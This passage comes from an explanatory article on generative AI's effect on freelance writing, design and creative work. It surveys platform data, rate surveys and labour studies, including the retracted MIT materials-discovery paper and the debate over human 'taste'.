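| Kind of work | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Change in share over a year |
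|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.41% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 9.98% | +16% |
| Marketing, PR and brand strategy | 1.31% | +18% |

Brand strategy involves a lot of judgment, so its growth fits the optimistic view. But making videos is production, and it grew almost as fast. How easily people can do each kind of work with a chatbot explains the pattern better. Writing makes up about a quarter of the ChatGPT conversations in the study, and video only 1%.

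An earlier study of more than three million job posts also fits this explanation. According to the University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market*, posts for work that ChatGPT can largely take over fell by about 24% relative to other work. Posts for "about us" pages fell by more than half, while those for creative writing and explainer videos gained. Proofreading also declined, even though it is entirely checking other people's work.

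Some companies have stopped using freelance platforms, a change that Stevens (2026) studied for the payments company Ramp in *Payrolls to Prompts*. Mediabistro's *Go Freelance* reports that more than half of the businesses that bought from these platforms in 2022 had stopped by 2025. The platforms' share of company spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share spent on AI models rose from zero to 2.85%. The AI share rose by more than five times as much as the platforms' share fell, so most of the AI spending can't have come from freelance budgets.

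### What editors and checkers earn

The Editorial Freelancers Association's *2026 Rate Chart* (2026) comes closest to separating production from review. More than 1,100 members reported what they charged in 2025:

| Hourly rate | Fiction | Business and marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | $35–45 | $45–60 |
| Copyediting | $40–50 | $50–60 |
| Line editing, for style | $50–60 | $55–75 |
| Developmental editing, for structure and content | $52.50–70 | $60–75 |
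| Ghostwriting | $80–100 | $87.50–125 |

Editors charge more for work that needs more judgment, but writing costs more than any kind of editing. Assessing a manuscript, which is almost pure evaluation, costs only $40 to $54 an hour. These rates are from people who found work, and they don't show how many hours clients booked.

These figures also don't show a trend. *Freelance editing rates are pathetic. Successful authors and editors must aim higher* reports that an earlier survey by the same association put developmental editing at $45 to $75 an hour. It now costs $50 to $95, depending on the genre, but other prices have risen too.

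*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) argues that checking AI output is becoming a badly paid job. Freelancers in Rajpal's ongoing interviews report that clients generate a draft themselves, then hire someone to correct it for less than they used to pay for original work. Translation agencies had already begun paying translators a reduced rate to correct machine translations.

A writer who is paid less per piece can earn more per hour. Suppose a writer used to earn $200 for an article that took four hours, and now gets $100 for correcting an AI draft. If the correction takes an hour and a half, hourly pay rises from $50 to $67. If it takes three hours, hourly pay falls to $33. Rajpal argues that repairing fluent but wrong text can take more care than writing from scratch, but does not measure how long corrections take.

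Checking work pays better when few people can do it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* reports a pay premium for training and evaluating AI models of 35 to 50% for the quarter of workers with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials, and close to zero for workers with routine tasks. A creative director who picks slogans could belong to either group.

### Experienced freelancers and beginners

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tested whether clients still prefer freelancers with strong profiles. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026 and used each person's self-description, credentials and reputation to predict how many contracts they would get. They classed freelancers as strong if they were in the half whose profiles had helped them most before ChatGPT.

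In the work most exposed to AI, such as translation, freelancers with strong profiles lost about 6.2% of their contracts relative to those with weak profiles, beyond any change in unexposed work. By the last year of data, the loss was 10.3%. If a strong profile used to bring twice as many contracts as a weak one, it would have brought about 1.8 times as many that year. Clients had also shifted towards cheaper freelancers by then.

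Siddiq and Zhang think clients expect AI to even out the quality of the work, and so see less reason to pay for an expert. Their study is some of the best evidence against the view that experts are gaining, but it counts contracts, not income. A designer who goes from ten contracts at $500 to seven at $800 has 30% fewer contracts but earns 12% more. *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change* found that freelancers more exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts.

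Hui, Reshef and Zhou report in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that freelancers in exposed occupations lost 2% of their contracts and 5% of their earnings in the first months after the new AI tools appeared. Experienced freelancers did particularly badly.

The University of Copenhagen's account seems to contradict this, because posts aimed at inexperienced freelancers fell more steeply than others. But beginners and experts could both be losing work. Clients may do the simplest jobs themselves with ChatGPT, which removes posts for beginners, and give some harder jobs to cheaper freelancers who use AI, which takes work from experts.

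*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Ten of the 11 in design and media used AI, and seven said it was replacing human work. One said that a logo used to take three to five days and now takes AI at most 15 minutes. Graphic design has kept almost all of its share of Upwork posts, but the number of posts doesn't show what clients pay for each logo.

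### Employees and artists

Gan scored almost 20,000 descriptions of work tasks by whether they involve execution (producing a first version) or evaluation. Gan found that American white-collar occupations with more execution have grown more slowly since at least 2012, with no clear change after 2022. The shift towards evaluation therefore began long before ChatGPT. The shift is mostly between broad fields, such as from office support to health care, so it is weak evidence about editors and writers in the same company.

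Between 2019 and 2025, average pay rose about 1% more in an occupation with ten percentage points more execution, the opposite of what one would expect if evaluation were earning a growing premium. This may not mean that anybody got a raise. If three copywriters earn $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000 and the company lays off the first, average pay rises from $60,000 to $70,000.

The evidence on young employees is clearer, but it concerns hiring. Gan cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell 16% in relative terms after late 2022, while pay changed little. In another study Gan cites, companies recruiting people to integrate generative AI cut junior employment by about 9% relative to other companies, mainly by hiring fewer juniors, while senior employment showed no break from its earlier trend. AI may not be the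 cause, because the jobs most exposed to it are often also the easiest to do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrinks sharply, often to almost nothing, once they account for remote work.

Artists' earnings have held up better than many people feared. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2025) compares more and less exposed artistic occupations in the United States from 2017 to 2024. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, reports little evidence of a broad fall in earnings. *Creative work in the age of generative AI* adds that AI seems to have changed what creative workers do before changing what they earn. But image and video models have improved a lot since 2024, and an average across all artists could hide gains for art directors and losses for illustrators.

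Surveys of creative workers also don't isolate pay for judgment. In ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026) of 573 people, the median income was £48,000 for in-house copywriters and £33,000 for freelancers. In-house staff may do more directing and reviewing, but their hours and job security also differ, so the gap doesn't measure pay for judgment. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) surveyed 1,433 creative workers and also found that job postings for creative professionals had risen over six months. But Adobe sells AI tools to these workers, and more postings don't necessarily mean higher pay.

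### The Toner-Rodgers study

For about six months, one study seemed to provide the missing evidence. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student at MIT, posted a paper about an AI tool for discovering materials at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data*, the paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. People widely cited its claim that scientists who were better at judging the AI's suggestions gained the most.

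In May 2025 MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", that it had asked for the paper to be withdrawn from arXiv, and that Toner-Rodgers had left the university. MIT did not publish the findings of its internal review, citing student privacy laws. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers thanked in a footnote to the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings.

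The claim about judgment may still be true, since economic models predict it under certain assumptions, but the only large field study supporting it can no longer be used as evidence. The Upwork data can't replace that study, because a strong profile reflects reputation, qualifications and self-promotion as well as judgment. Experiments in which AI helps weaker writers most don't refute the claim, because they mainly measure how well people write with AI, and a poor writer can still have good judgment.

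A proper test would first measure how well people pick the best of several candidates, then give an AI tool to a random half of those people. If the claim is right, the tool should add most to the output of the people who chose best.

### Whether people who stop producing lose their judgment

The best data on this come from programmers. Before developers add new code to a shared project, colleagues usually read it line by line and suggest corrections. *Will AI Allow Us to Have More and Better Ideas?* (Uren, 2026) describes a study by Sik Chung of more than 23,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, some of which handed this checking to a bot.

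After a project adopted a bot, its developers' suggestions rose by about 15% at first and by about 5% over the longer term, compared with similar projects. The number of useful ideas, meaning those the project leader accepted, also rose at first but returned to its old level within four to six months. Useless ideas were still more common a year later. Developers' discussions had become shorter and shallower, and focused more on new features and less on details of the code. Chung concludes that the developers no longer understood the project well enough to filter their own ideas.

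Another possible explanation is that developers propose more ideas but the leader accepts the same number as before, perhaps for lack of time. If developers used to propose 100 ideas and now propose 105, and the leader still accepts 40, the share of useful ideas falls only from 40% to 38%. The early surge in accepted ideas counts against this explanation, but the leader may have made a special effort at first.

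The data end in mid-2022, so the bots were also much simpler than today's AI. Chung thinks generative AI may have a larger effect, since it takes over more of the reasoning. The developers seem to have lost touch with a changing project rather than lost a skill. A marketer who lets AI read all the customer complaints could lose touch with runners in the same way and still write well.

Writing and design have arguments and anecdotes but hardly any measurements. Rajpal expects writers who only correct AI drafts to get worse at writing from lack of practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) traces this worry to Bainbridge (1983), who pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks while weakening the skills they need for them. It also cites a review of 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms, which concluded that people largely can't do the checking these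 policies require. If so, some poor checking that looks like skill loss may occur because people were never good at the task.

An agency could test this by having half of its trainees write slogans for a year while the other half choose among AI slogans. Both groups would then try to pick which slogans had won past live tests. If the trainees who wrote slogans did no better, the agency would have less reason to worry about losing its future creative directors.

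### The argument about taste

According to *GenAI and Creative Labor* (2026), an article in the journal *Work and Occupations*, people have long thought creative work was hard to automate because it depends on human judgment, interpretation and expression. In 2026 many people in the technology industry started calling this human advantage "taste". Huxiu's *当我们谈论品味的时候，到底在谈论什么？* (2026) traces the discussion to Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, who wrote that when anyone can make anything, what matters is what you choose to make. Two days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called taste "a new core skill".

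Huxiu points out that people use the word for three abilities: choosing what is worth doing, getting it right, and knowing when to stop. Graham's remark is about the first, which is judgment in Hill's sense. The growth of brand strategy on Upwork is consistent with clients wanting more of this judgment, but the category makes up just over 1% of posts, and nobody has shown that pay for it has risen.

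The accuracy of judgment is easier to test, and the case for a human advantage in it is weaker. Nan Yu, head of product at the software company Linear, doubts that most people have better taste than AI. But in Dooskin's study, neither the experts nor the AI showed much skill at predicting an audience's response.

There is hardly any evidence on knowing when to stop refining. The bigger budgets for AI-related projects could mean that clients are paying for useful refinement, or that they don't know when a slogan is good enough.

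*LLMs don't have Taste Buds* (Moussa, 2026) describes taste as something people develop by making things and often can't put into words, which makes it hard to pass on to an AI agent. But a reward model can learn someone's taste from their past decisions, without an explanation. A director who has approved 500 slogans and rejected 5,000 has already produced the training data. Huxiu accepts that models can learn established styles this way, but argues that new work has no past verdicts to learn from. This seems right, although people also tend to rate unfamiliar ideas lower.

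Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *But where does taste come from?*, argues that people develop taste by trying things and failing. Admirers of Steve Jobs and the record producer Rick Rubin point out that neither did the hands-on work, but Lemmer-Webber replies that both chose among the work of exceptional people, whereas a language model tends towards the average. The experiments on variety partly support this claim about models, although better prompts increased variety.

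Lemmer-Webber also suspects that using AI weakens taste. Readers of one blogger's essay on taste thought a language model had written it, and the blogger admitted to having picked up the models' rhythm after a year of working with them. This is only one case. Lemmer-Webber advises using these tools as little as possible, but many professionals would find that hard. In the ProCopywriters survey, 35% of copywriters said that a client, colleague or employer required them to use AI, nearly twice as many as a year earlier.
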